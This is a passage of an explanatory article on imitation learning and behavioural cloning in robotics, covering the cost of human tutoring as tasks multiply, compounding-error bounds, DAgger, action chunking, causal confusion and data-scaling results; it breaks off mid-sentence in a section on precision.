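# The cost of learning from human demonstrations as tasks multiply, and the limits of behavioural cloning

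## What is learning from demonstrations, and why might it cost more as tasks are added?

Learning from demonstrations means teaching a machine a skill by showing it examples, instead of programming it or leaving it to trial and error. For example, a person steers a robot arm to fold a towel while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. A learning algorithm then fits a rule for predicting the movements from the images. Most of the research concerns robots, but the same method can train a program to drive a car or fly a simulated aircraft.

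A demonstration is a recording of a person, the tutor, doing a task once, usually as a sequence of observations (camera images, joint angles) and actions (motor commands). The tutor may also correct the machine or answer its questions. The policy is the learned rule that turns what the machine observes into its next action. Imitation learning covers every method that learns behaviour from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning, the simplest of these, trains the policy to predict the tutor's action from each recorded observation, treating that action as correct.

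Tutors often demonstrate by teleoperation, controlling the robot by hand or remotely so that the recording contains the robot's own movements. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) also allows the demonstrator to be a scripted controller or an already trained policy, neither of which gets tired or needs to be paid.

### The cloning objective

A set of demonstrations breaks up into M pairs of an observation and an action. Fifty demonstrations of 200 decisions each give 10,000 pairs. Santana derives the training objective from a simple question: how probable would the tutor's recorded actions be if the policy had been choosing? If the pairs count as independent, the answer is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to each recorded action. Computers handle long products of small numbers badly, so one takes the logarithm, which turns the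 product into a sum, and flips the sign so that a better fit means a smaller number. Averaged over the pairs, this is the negative log-likelihood:

L(θ) = −(1/M) Σᵢ ln π(aᵢ | oᵢ, θ)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and π(aᵢ | oᵢ, θ) is the probability the policy assigns to the tutor's action aᵢ after observation oᵢ. Training changes θ in small steps, each in the direction that lowers L.

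Take a gripper with three possible actions (move left, move right, close) and three recorded pairs. The probabilities are invented.

| Observation | Tutor's action | Probability early in training | Loss | Probability later | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup to the left | Move left | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Cup to the right | Move right | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Cup between the fingers | Close | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
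| Average | | | 1.12 | | 0.28 |

Early on, the policy would have produced all three of the tutor's actions with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 3.5%, and later with probability of about 43%. Most of the improvement comes from the third pair, because the logarithm makes the loss steep where the policy gave the tutor's action a low probability. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, the usual loss is the squared distance between the tutor's action and the policy's. If the tutor steered 10 degrees and the policy outputs 7, the loss is 9.

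The same objective has another reading, which *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) sets out: minimising L is equivalent to minimising the average divergence between the tutor's choice of actions and the policy's, measured on the recorded observations. The last four words matter. A cup lying on its side appears in none of the three pairs, so no term in L depends directly on what the policy does with one. (The gap between the situations in the recordings and those met in use is called distribution shift, and small copying errors tend to widen it.)

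The same applies to tasks. A policy for several tasks takes a task label or a written instruction as part of its observation, and a task that nobody demonstrated adds no term to the sum. Any ability the policy has on that task comes from the task's resemblance to those in the data.

In reinforcement learning, the machine learns without demonstrations, by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward when they go well, and adjusting its policy to collect more of it. Cloning needs neither a reward nor any further contact with the environment, as *SynIL* (2026), a paper on learning from imperfect demonstrations, points out. Reinforcement learning takes many attempts. On a real robot, each one uses time, equipment and energy, and often a person has to supervise or put the objects back, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues note in *Physical AI* (2026), their survey of the field. Each new task also still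 requires human work, because common reinforcement learning techniques need an engineer to supply a reward function for it, as Nguyen and Oudeyer observe in *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills* (2013).

### From ALVINN to imitation learning

Histories of behavioural cloning often begin with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN* reported training the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the correct turn. He had not yet trained it on a human driver's steering, though he hoped to. He used generated images because real ones would be difficult to collect. The network would need examples of roads under many conditions, and changing the camera's angle would mean collecting a whole new set.

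A later version learned from a human driver. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau had a person drive the van at about 4 miles per hour for roughly five minutes while the network learned to match the steering. It could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road it had never encountered. He trained separate networks for different settings, including a dirt access road, a paved bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Because a competent driver never shows the network how to get back to the middle of the road, he created those examples by shifting each camera image sideways in software.

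Factory robotics took up demonstrations earlier. *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) dates the interest to the start of the 1980s, when the method looked like a way to cut the cost of programming robots by hand. An operator guided the robot's arm through the task, the system stored positions and forces, and software divided the recording into subgoals joined by simple movements. Researchers gradually moved from replaying one recording to generalising across several, and the name changed from "programming by demonstration" to "imitation learning".

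The term "behavioural cloning" belongs to a third line of work, on capturing the skill of human operators. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a 1992 experiment in which three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times in a simulator, producing about 90,000 recorded events. The researchers built a separate autopilot from each person's data because people hold an aircraft level in different ways. They divided the flight into seven stages and fitted four decision trees (nested if-then rules) to each stage, one per control, for a total of 28 trees per pilot. The clones could fly the plan, but they could fail entirely in situations that the logs didn't cover.

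Today's systems are far larger, but according to *SynIL*, recent robot foundation models (large policies trained on broad collections of robot data) follow almost the same procedure as behavioural cloning. Expert data is also still often scarce, which *DexDICE* (2026), a paper on imitating separate experts in safety and in performance, gives as the reason some methods also use demonstrations of uncertain quality.

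### Nguyen's claim

The roboticist Sao Mai Nguyen argues that this scarcity gets worse as tasks multiply. In her habilitation thesis (for a French qualification to supervise research), *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, Nguyen (2024) writes that imitation learning has performed poorly on multi-task learning, including hierarchical tasks, which are composed of simpler ones. As the number of tasks grows, she writes, "the number of data needed and the required quality of data from tutors increase", and so human tutoring costs more.

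She also lists reasons why depending on humans is difficult, taken from Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn's 2007 book on imitation in robots, humans and animals. People have limited patience, attention and memory. Their demonstrations are sparse, and are missing entirely for some parts of what the robot should learn. Their input can be ambiguous or suboptimal. There is also the correspondence problem of working out which action of the robot's body matches an action of a different body, such as the tutor's.

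Most of that list is older than the current methods. Nguyen and Oudeyer gave nearly the same list in 2013, without attention and memory, and without the sentence about the number of tasks. They wrote that such limits help to explain why most studies of robot motor skills had taught only a few movements each, an observation Nguyen repeats in 2024. This is weak evidence that the cost rises as tasks are added. A laboratory may teach few movements because each one is expensive, or because a few are enough to test an algorithm. The observation also dates from before robot foundation models.

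Nguyen argues for the claim but doesn't measure it. She cites no study for her sentences on multi-task performance and cost, and she doesn't compare the number of demonstrations needed for five tasks and for fifty. Citing a 2021 study by Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues, she says that the old limits persist in cloning with deep neural networks, with a greater reliance on demonstration data, but this doesn't address what happens when tasks are added. In her own algorithms, the learner weighs its expected progress against the cost of asking a tutor, but she set that cost as an arbitrary constant. The claim is best taken as a hypothesis from someone with long experience of teaching robots.

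### Counting the cost

Testing it requires some bookkeeping. For K tasks, the cost of tutoring is

C(K) = Σₖ (nₖ × tₖ × w) + V

where the sum runs over the tasks, nₖ is the number of demonstrations for task k, tₖ is the time that one demonstration takes, w is the price of an hour of the tutor's time, and V is the cost of checking: reviewing recordings, throwing out bad ones and testing the policy. The time tₖ has to include putting the objects back and repeating failed attempts, since a tutor is no less busy while resetting a table. Gao and colleagues likewise count human effort, along with time, data, computation and energy, when they define how efficiently a robot acquires a skill.

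The answer also depends on how we define a task. Bain and Sammut's simulated flight is one task if we count the whole flight plan, or seven if we count each manoeuvre. Counting seven makes the average demonstration time per task look seven times smaller, even though the pilots spend the same total time flying.

Suppose a demonstration takes two minutes and a tutor earns $30 an hour. Ignoring the cost of checking, each demonstration costs $1, so ten tasks with 50 demonstrations each cost $500. Here are three hypothetical cases in which the number of tasks doubles.

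| What happens at 20 tasks | Demonstrations | Total cost | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task still needs 50 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $50 |
| The ten new tasks need only 20 each | 700 | $700 | $35 |
| All twenty tasks now need 80 each | 1,600 | $1,600 | $80 |

The total rises in every row, as it must if each new task needs at least one new demonstration and the old tasks don't need fewer. A policy could avoid this increase only by performing new tasks from an instruction alone, and someone would still have to check that it does. If Nguyen's "number of data needed" means the total over all tasks, her claim is nearly a matter of arithmetic, and few people would dispute it.

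The main disagreement is over how much demonstration each task needs as more are added. The amount falls if tasks share something that the policy can learn once, such as how to grasp a handle. It rises if training on one task damages performance on another, because the tutor then has to supply extra demonstrations to repair the damage. The cloning objective does not determine which effect is larger. As a baseline, ALVINN needed about five minutes of driving per road type, so four types take about twenty minutes and a fifth would presumably take another five. But ALVINN used a separate network for each road type, so the constant time per type follows from a design in which tasks could neither share learning nor damage each other. Pomerleau was then still developing ways to combine the networks into a single system.

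Nguyen gives no mechanism by which the quality of demonstrations would need to rise with the number of tasks. Better demonstrations do cost more, even when their number stays the same, because careful work is slower, skilled tutors charge more and strict checking rejects more recordings. Cloning assumes, as Santana says, that the tutor acts optimally, so a clumsy recording is a bad example however many tasks the policy learns.

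The number of tasks might still matter if a longer list brings in more tutors with conflicting habits. When two pilots respond differently to the same instrument readings, a policy that minimises squared error averages their responses into one that neither pilot would have made. But learning can also remove some human sloppiness. Bain and Sammut report a "clean-up effect" in autopilots learned from pilots' logs. The logs contained many spurious actions, but pruning the decision trees appeared to remove them, and the autopilot flew very smoothly. However, each autopilot had learned from one pilot and one flight plan.

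## Why do small copying errors grow as a task goes on?

A cloned policy learns from the situations its demonstrator encountered, but in use it meets the situations that its own actions produce. A good driver rarely strays from the middle of the road, so Pomerleau added sideways-shifted images to his recordings. Without them, when the policy steers slightly wrong, the van drifts a few centimetres and the camera image looks a little less like anything in the recordings. The next steering error is then likely to be bigger, which takes the van further from the situations in the recordings. Researchers call this departure from the training data distribution shift, and they call the resulting growth in errors compounding error.

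An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph has no effect on the next one.

### The T²ε bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out a limit on this growth. Suppose a task takes T decisions, and each decision receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (worst possible). Let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the tutor's, averaged over the situations the tutor reaches. Then the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the tutor's by at most T²ε. For a tutor who always acts the same way in the same situation, the argument takes four steps.

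1. Let εₜ be the probability of a wrong action at decision t, in the situations the tutor reaches at that point. These probabilities average ε, so they add up to Tε.
2. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the tutor would have done, so it is still in one of the tutor's situations. The chance that its first mistake comes at decision t is therefore at most εₜ.
3. After that mistake, the training error tells us nothing about what the policy will do. In the worst case, this decision and all the later ones cost 1 each, which makes T − t + 1 in total, and never more than T.
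4. Multiplying the chance of each first mistake by its worst cost and adding up gives Σₜ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σₜ εₜ = T × Tε = T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 50, the bound is 0.001 × 2,500 = 2.5 bad steps per rollout. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected number would be Tε, or 0.05. At 100 decisions, which a robot choosing ten actions a second makes in ten seconds, the two figures are 10 and 0.1.

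A simple example reaches the worst-case bound. A delivery cart starts at a junction between a walkway and a storeroom. Steps on the walkway cost nothing, and each step in the storeroom, including the wrong turn itself, costs 1. The tutor would know how to reverse out of the storeroom but never enters it, so no demonstration shows how. Suppose the cloned policy turns into the storeroom in 5% of rollouts, stays there, and makes no mistakes on the walkway. Its average error over the tutor's 50 decisions is 0.05/50 = 0.001, and its expected cost is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which equals the bound. If there were a storeroom door at every step and a 0.001 chance of entering each one, later mistakes would leave fewer steps to spend in a storeroom, so the expected cost would be about 1.25, still 25 times the linear figure.

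In many real tasks, copying errors grow less than they do in the storeroom. How much they grow depends on how strongly a policy's outputs influence its later inputs, and this influence is weak in handwriting recognition. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, had a program read words letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter as one of its inputs. Training it with its own guesses as that input, instead of the correct previous letters, raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%.

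The number of tasks, K, doesn't appear in the bound, and adding a task makes none of the others longer. Compounding error therefore makes each task harder to learn from demonstrations, but by itself it doesn't make that difficulty depend on K. It would, however, magnify any increase in ε caused by training on more tasks. If extra tasks raised ε from 0.001 to 0.002, the worst case on a 50-step task would go from 2.5 bad steps to 5.

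### DAgger

Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. Extra laps by the human tutor didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., where the tutor was a planning program, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

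Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples as follows.

1. The tutor performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task, and the computer records the situations it reaches.
3. The tutor labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The learner adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
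5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a number of rounds, and the policy that does best in validation is the final one.

In the early rounds, the tutor can also take some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't add many situations to the data that a better one would never reach. In the kart game, each round added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did.

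DAgger guarantees that at least one of the policies it trains has an expected cost that exceeds the tutor's by at most uTε_N plus a constant. ε_N is the lowest average error that any single available policy could achieve over the situations collected in all the rounds. It may be larger than ε, since the policy has to fit recoveries as well as normal driving. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the tutor takes over immediately afterwards. If the tutor needs one more costly step to reverse out of the storeroom, then u = 2, and with ε_N = 0.001 the part of the bound that grows with T is 2 × 50 × 0.001 = 0.1 instead of 2.5. If the wrong turn instead sends the cart down a stairwell, the tutor's labels don't help because even the tutor can't undo the mistake, so u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

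The proof also requires the number of rounds to be roughly proportional to uT and the training loss to be strongly convex, which gives it a single well-defined minimum. Neural network training losses generally aren't strongly convex.

DAgger takes more work from the tutor than the same number of demonstrations would. The tutor has to come back after every round and name the right action while somebody else is in control. The kart controller made five decisions a second, so a round of 1,000 labels covers 200 seconds of driving, and fifteen rounds take 50 minutes if the tutor can label at driving speed. Other tasks can need more. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found that DAgger needed tens of thousands of labels to do well with a simulated hopping robot, though only hundreds for a simple simulated task of driving a car up a hill. Both tasks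 had been made harder by adding a misleading input. Later methods reduce the number of labels by choosing when to ask the tutor.

### When the quadratic growth disappears

For more than a decade, the T²ε bound was a standard reason to keep the tutor involved. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain cloning can often do as well. It analysed cloning with the log loss, the negative log-likelihood from section 1. If the learner can represent the tutor's policy and its set of possible policies isn't too complex, the extra cost grows at most linearly with T for a deterministic tutor. If the total cost of a rollout also has a fixed upper limit, as when a task either succeeds or fails, the extra cost needn't grow with T.

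A counting argument shows why. Suppose the learner has m candidate policies, all deterministic, and one of them is the tutor's. It receives n demonstrations and keeps any candidate that agrees with every recorded action. Consider a candidate that would depart from the tutor's actions somewhere in a fraction p of rollouts. It survives all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore at most m × e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives

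p = ln(m/0.05) / n

With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, p is about 1.7%. The horizon doesn't appear in the formula because a whole demonstration counts as one test, and a single wrong action anywhere in it eliminates a candidate. On a pass-or-fail task, the policy fails at most 1.7 percentage points more often than the tutor, whether the task takes 50 decisions or 5,000. If each step can carry a penalty of up to 1, the policy's total penalty exceeds the tutor's by at most 1.7% of T.

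This result is consistent with the older one. Ross and Bagnell hold the error per decision fixed as the task gets longer, so the chance of going wrong somewhere rises. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more evidence. Their comparison is more useful for estimating how much tutoring a task requires, since a tutor supplies demonstrations and not error rates, though longer demonstrations also take longer to give.

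The number of candidate policies, m, can depend on the horizon T. If the policy may use a separate rule at each of T decisions, with k options for each rule, then m = kᵀ and ln m = T × ln k, which makes the worst-case cost quadratic in T again. Knowing how the environment responds to actions can reduce this cost. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, proved that with this knowledge, a finite number of states and a deterministic tutor, the extra cost grows as T^1.5, and that no method can improve on this rate. At T = 50, T^1.5 is about 354, compared with 2,500 for T².

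Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, having a tutor label the learner's own rollouts can't improve on cloning in the worst case. They counted whole annotated rollouts, so their result doesn't settle whether a tutor could save time by labelling only a few moments in each.

### When the learner can't represent what the tutor does

Assuming that the tutor's rule is among the candidates is a strong assumption when the tutor is human, because people may respond to things the robot's camera can't see. The assumption also fails when the policy network is too small to represent that rule. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that when the assumption fails, the learner may be unable to stay on the tutor's path at all. The paper defines a condition on the set of policies, "reward-agnostic policy completeness", under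 which efficient algorithms still avoid quadratic growth in error.

Interaction with the tutor can help here for a reason that has little to do with task length. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a learner representing the tutor's policy and representing the tutor's value function, which gives the total reward to expect from taking an action now and following the tutor afterwards. The value function can be much simpler than the policy. If a robot can pass a table equally well on either side, the tutor's choice of side may follow no pattern worth learning, but the value function gives both sides the same value.

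Their algorithm, OVI, learns one decision at a time, from first to last, without seeing any rewards. It runs the policy learned so far up to the decision in question, and the tutor labels the situations it reaches. OVI then searches its set of value functions for the one under which the tutor's actions score furthest above the policy's, and shifts the policy towards the actions that score highly under that function. After many repetitions it moves on to the next decision.

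Viano and colleagues proved that this works whenever the learner can represent the tutor's value function. They also proved that demonstrations alone aren't enough under that assumption. They constructed a family of problems with only two decisions and two candidate value functions, where the number of demonstrations any learner needs without interaction is proportional to the number of states.

In four simulated control tasks, their tutor was a trained network with two layers of 64 units. They gave cloning 10 demonstrations, and DAgger and OVI 10 rounds of labels. Cloning and DAgger did well when the learner's network was as wide as the tutor's but got worse as it shrank, whereas OVI still did well with only two units per layer. However, OVI's guarantee is weak on long tasks, because the number of labels it allows for grows with at least the fifth power of T. The tasks were small, and the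 tutor was a program that could answer any number of questions.

### Continuous actions

The counting argument relies on exact matches. A policy can match the tutor exactly for a whole rollout when it chooses among left, right and close, but it practically never can when it chooses a steering angle. If the tutor turns 10 degrees and the policy turns 9.98, the rollout departs from the tutor's at once. How well the policy does then depends on whether small deviations fade or grow.

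Suppose a cart should stay on a line, and any deviation shrinks by 10% at each step without steering. The tutor is always exactly on the line and never steers. The cloned policy makes a steering error of 1 millimetre at every step and also steers away from the line by 20% of its current deviation. Each deviation is now multiplied by 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 per step, and after 50 steps the cart is about 1.16 metres off the line. Without the faulty 20% response, it would be 1 centimetre off. The policies with and without this response behave identically on the line, where all the training data lie, so they have the same training error.

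Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that no learning algorithm removes this danger for simple policies. They built a family of problems in which the environment is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out, and the tutor is smooth and deterministic. If the learner's policy is also smooth and deterministic and depends only on the current state, its error in use can be exponentially larger in T than its error on the tutor's data. The proof uses two environments, each with a tutor that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations are too few to tell which environment is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe in both environments but would copy either tutor poorly, while any policy that copies well destabilises one of the environments.

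The result doesn't cover policies that jump abruptly between actions, remember earlier states, or vary their randomness with the situation. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the tutor's usual path. In a 30-step simulation, ordinary cloning with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, and it improved further when it executed four or eight actions at a time. Sending random commands or none at all produced larger errors at first, but those errors didn't build up, and both approaches ended up doing better than every learned policy. The simulation was built to be difficult, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary robot tasks behave this way.

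Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when the environment is unstable, as with a pole balanced on a hand, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

### Action chunks and added noise

In action chunking, a common technique in robot learning, the policy looks once, then carries out a sequence of actions without looking again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that this can be safer than looking before every action when the environment is stable, although engineers usually worry that acting blind is risky. With long enough chunks, the policy's error in use is at most a constant multiple of its error on the demonstrations, however long the task.

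The cart shows how this can happen. Suppose the policy responds to a deviation d by planning steering actions of 0.2d, 0.18d, 0.162d and so on, fading by 10% each time. If it observes the cart at every step and uses only the first action of each new plan, sixteen steps multiply the deviation by 1.1¹⁶, or about 4.6. If it carries out all sixteen planned actions without observing again, the deviation shrinks to 0.84 of its original size, because the cart's own tendency to return to the line has time to outweigh the bad steering. A chunk of eight actions leaves the deviation 20% larger. The proof requires the planned actions to fade in this way, as they would in some stable environment, but the policy's implicit model of the environment can be wrong. The necessary chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system.

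Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated task of hanging a tool, with 100 demonstrations from a trained policy. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate, but training the imitating policy to predict further ahead made little difference. Low-level controllers in this task moved the gripper to each commanded position, which made the system stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such controllers, chunking made performance much worse.

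Unstable systems therefore need different data. The paper's second remedy is to disturb the tutor by having the robot add a random nudge to each action. The recording stores the action the tutor intended and the situations that the nudges lead to, so the demonstrations show how to respond slightly off the usual path. This is the information missing from the cart's data. Half the demonstrations stay free of noise so that the policy also learns the undisturbed path. If the behaviour is smooth and the tutor can recover from small disturbances, the error in use grows at most linearly with T, relative to the error on this mixed data.

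On HalfCheetah, nudges of about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1 improved performance, but storing the nudged actions as if the tutor had intended them ruined it. Adding noise worked about as well as DAgger, and sometimes better on a simulated humanoid. This is a promising way to reduce the tutor's work, because the tutor gives all the demonstrations in one session and never has to label the learner's mistakes. But the tutors in these tests were trained policies, which respond to a nudge instantly. People may react more slowly and may dislike controlling a robot that twitches. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous work.

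These results rest on different assumptions, which are easiest to see side by side. Their growth rates aren't directly comparable because some results fix the error on the training data and others fix the number of demonstrations.

| Result | What it assumes | Growth with the horizon T |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | A fixed rate of mistakes on the tutor's states | Up to T² |
| Ross and colleagues (DAgger) | The tutor labels the learner's states and can undo its mistakes cheaply | T |
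| Rajaraman and colleagues | Finite states, known environment, deterministic tutor | T^1.5 |
| Foster and colleagues | The learner can represent the tutor's rule and match its actions exactly | T, or none if total cost is bounded |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, ordinary demonstrations, a simple smooth policy | Exponential in the worst case |
| Zhang and colleagues, chunks | Continuous actions, stable environment | None |
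| Zhang and colleagues, noise | Continuous actions, smooth system, tutor who recovers from nudges | T |

Robot arms have continuous actions, so the last three rows are most relevant to them. A text generator chooses from a fixed list of words or word fragments and is closer to the case that Foster and colleagues analysed.

### Causal confusion

All of these bounds limit how much larger the error in use can be than the error on the training data. One reason for a large gap is causal confusion, in which the policy learns to rely on a cue that accompanies the tutor's action but doesn't cause it. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. On the road, it brakes only when the light is on, but the light comes on only when it brakes. A policy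 trained on the same images with the dashboard hidden has to use the pedestrian in front of the car instead, and drives well.

To test the idea, they added the tutor's previous action to the inputs in five simulated tasks, including three Atari games, where it appeared as a small number on the screen. With the extra input, policies either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same performance or never reached it. In Pong, the policy with the extra input played worse than the normal policy, even though it was better at predicting the tutor's held-out actions.

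Real inputs can contain such cues without anyone planting them. De Haan and colleagues discuss Dequan Wang and colleagues' driving experiment in a realistic video game. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't. But it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely. A policy is especially likely to rely on the previous action, because tutors' actions change little from one moment to the next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this case separately, as the copycat problem.

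Causal confusion adds to the cost of checking (V in section 1's formula). Held-out demonstrations contain the same misleading cue as the training data, so a low error on them can't rule out causal confusion. Someone has to run the policy on each task to check for it.

DAgger can fix this, since the tutor's labels show when to brake with the light off, but it takes many labels. The method of de Haan and colleagues needs fewer. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it can act on any subset, then test different subsets to find the one that works. On the hill-climbing car and the hopping robot, a few tens of trial runs closed most of the gap with no further help from the tutor, but somebody has to define a score for each run. Asking the tutor instead of scoring runs also worked on these two tasks, but not on the Atari games.

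Other repairs use neither scores nor questions. The copycat paper's learner trains only on existing recordings. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, 2023) started the system from chosen positions to work out which inputs to hide. They demonstrated this on two small simulated systems, a cart balancing a pole and a two-jointed arm.

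## How many demonstrations does one task need?

The number depends mainly on how much variation the policy has to handle and how precise its movements have to be. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025), a paper on robust imitation, used between one and five demonstrations for opening a simulated door. *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022) used 12,000 demonstrations from 24 meeting rooms, plus 36,000 in simulation, to teach a wheeled robot to push doors open without hitting anything. The robot succeeded in 94% of 80 attempts on four doors that weren't in its training data.

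Figures like these record what researchers chose to collect, which may be more than the task needs or too little.

### Averages from large collections

*BC-Z* mostly covers 100 tabletop tasks, such as standing a bottle upright. For 14,769 of its 25,877 demonstrations, a person supervised a policy controlling the robot and took over when it seemed about to fail. In this variant of DAgger, the person doesn't have to specify the right action while the policy is in control. For *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) spent 17 months collecting about 130,000 demonstrations on 13 robots and trained one policy that could follow over 700 instructions with a 97% success rate.

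In *RoboAgent*, Bharadhwaj, Vakil and colleagues (2023) deliberately limited themselves to 7,500 demonstrations for 38 kitchen tasks. In *ALOHA Unleashed*, Zhao, Tompson and colleagues (2024) had 35 operators record over 26,000 demonstrations of just five two-armed tasks, including tying shoelaces and hanging up a shirt.

| Collection | Demonstrations | Tasks | Average per task | What counts as a task |
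|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | 25,877 | 100 | 259 | A written command |
| Brohan and colleagues | About 130,000 | Over 700 | Under 190 | A written instruction |
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | 7,500 | 38 | 197 | One skill applied to one object |
| Zhao and colleagues | 26,241 | 5 | 5,248 | A whole job, such as hanging up a shirt |

The averages depend heavily on what each paper counts as a task. Brohan and colleagues count picking up an apple and picking up a can as two tasks. Jang and colleagues sort their 100 tasks into nine skills, and if each skill counted as one task, their average would be about 2,875 demonstrations per task.

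All the teams except Zhao's also trained one policy on all their tasks, so a task may have needed fewer demonstrations than it would have alone. Jang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of four other tasks, using more than 300 demonstrations per task, and none of the policies ever succeeded. Even thousands of demonstrations can leave a policy unreliable. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy on 5,133 demonstrations of shoelace tying, and it succeeded in 70% of rollouts when the shoe was centred with its laces extended, and in 40% when the shoe could sit at an angle with its laces unflattened.

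### New rooms and new objects

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the effect of variation directly. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 rollouts, mostly on two tasks: pouring from a bottle into a mug, and putting a computer mouse on its pad. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper fitted with a camera, so they could work in many places without bringing a robot. The researchers trained each policy on one task, then tested it with rooms or objects that weren't in its training data. Testers scored each step without knowing which policy was running, and a perfect performance counted as 1.

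In the most demanding experiment, the researchers paired each of 32 environments with a different object and recorded 120 demonstrations of each pair. Policies trained on more pairs did better in new places with new objects, and the improvement roughly followed a power law. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a corresponding factor. For the mouse task, the gap between the policy's score and a perfect 1 is approximately

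gap = 1.26 × (number of pairs)^−0.683

Doubling the number of pairs multiplies the gap by 2^−0.683, or about 0.62. Halving the gap takes about 2.8 times as many pairs, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 29 times as many.

| Environment-object pairs | Measured gap | Gap from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
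| 32 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The equation fits the data only loosely. It predicts a gap of 1.26 for a single pair, although the gap can't be more than 1, and at 32 pairs the policy did better than predicted. Extrapolating from so loose a fit to six points is risky. Lin and colleagues calculate that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, 37 times as many as they had, but they did not test this.

Adding demonstrations of the same pairs raised scores at first, but scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, or about 400 in total for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. In another experiment, with 16 environments and 64 objects, a policy trained on 800 demonstrations of the mouse task scored 0.66, and one trained on 6,400 scored 0.63.

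A possible reason, based on the counting argument in section 2, is that another hundred recordings at the same desk can't rule out a policy that fails only on glass tables.

At 50 demonstrations per pair, the equation predicts that a score of 0.9 requires 41 pairs, or about 2,050 demonstrations, and that 0.99 requires nearly 60,000 demonstrations. To check the rule of 50, Lin and colleagues collected 1,600 demonstrations each of folding towels and unplugging chargers. The policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of rollouts, respectively, in eight new environments. But all four tasks are short, and the researchers expect more dexterous ones to need more demonstrations per pair. In *HubEgo-100K*, Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) cite experiments with other robot data that show the same dependence on varied scenes, though they have an interest in this conclusion because they are promoting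 a dataset built for variety.

### Tighter tolerances

Precision can be more expensive still. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, had a simulated arm push a square peg into a square hole and varied the clearance between them from 10 millimetres down to 4. They found that the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate fits

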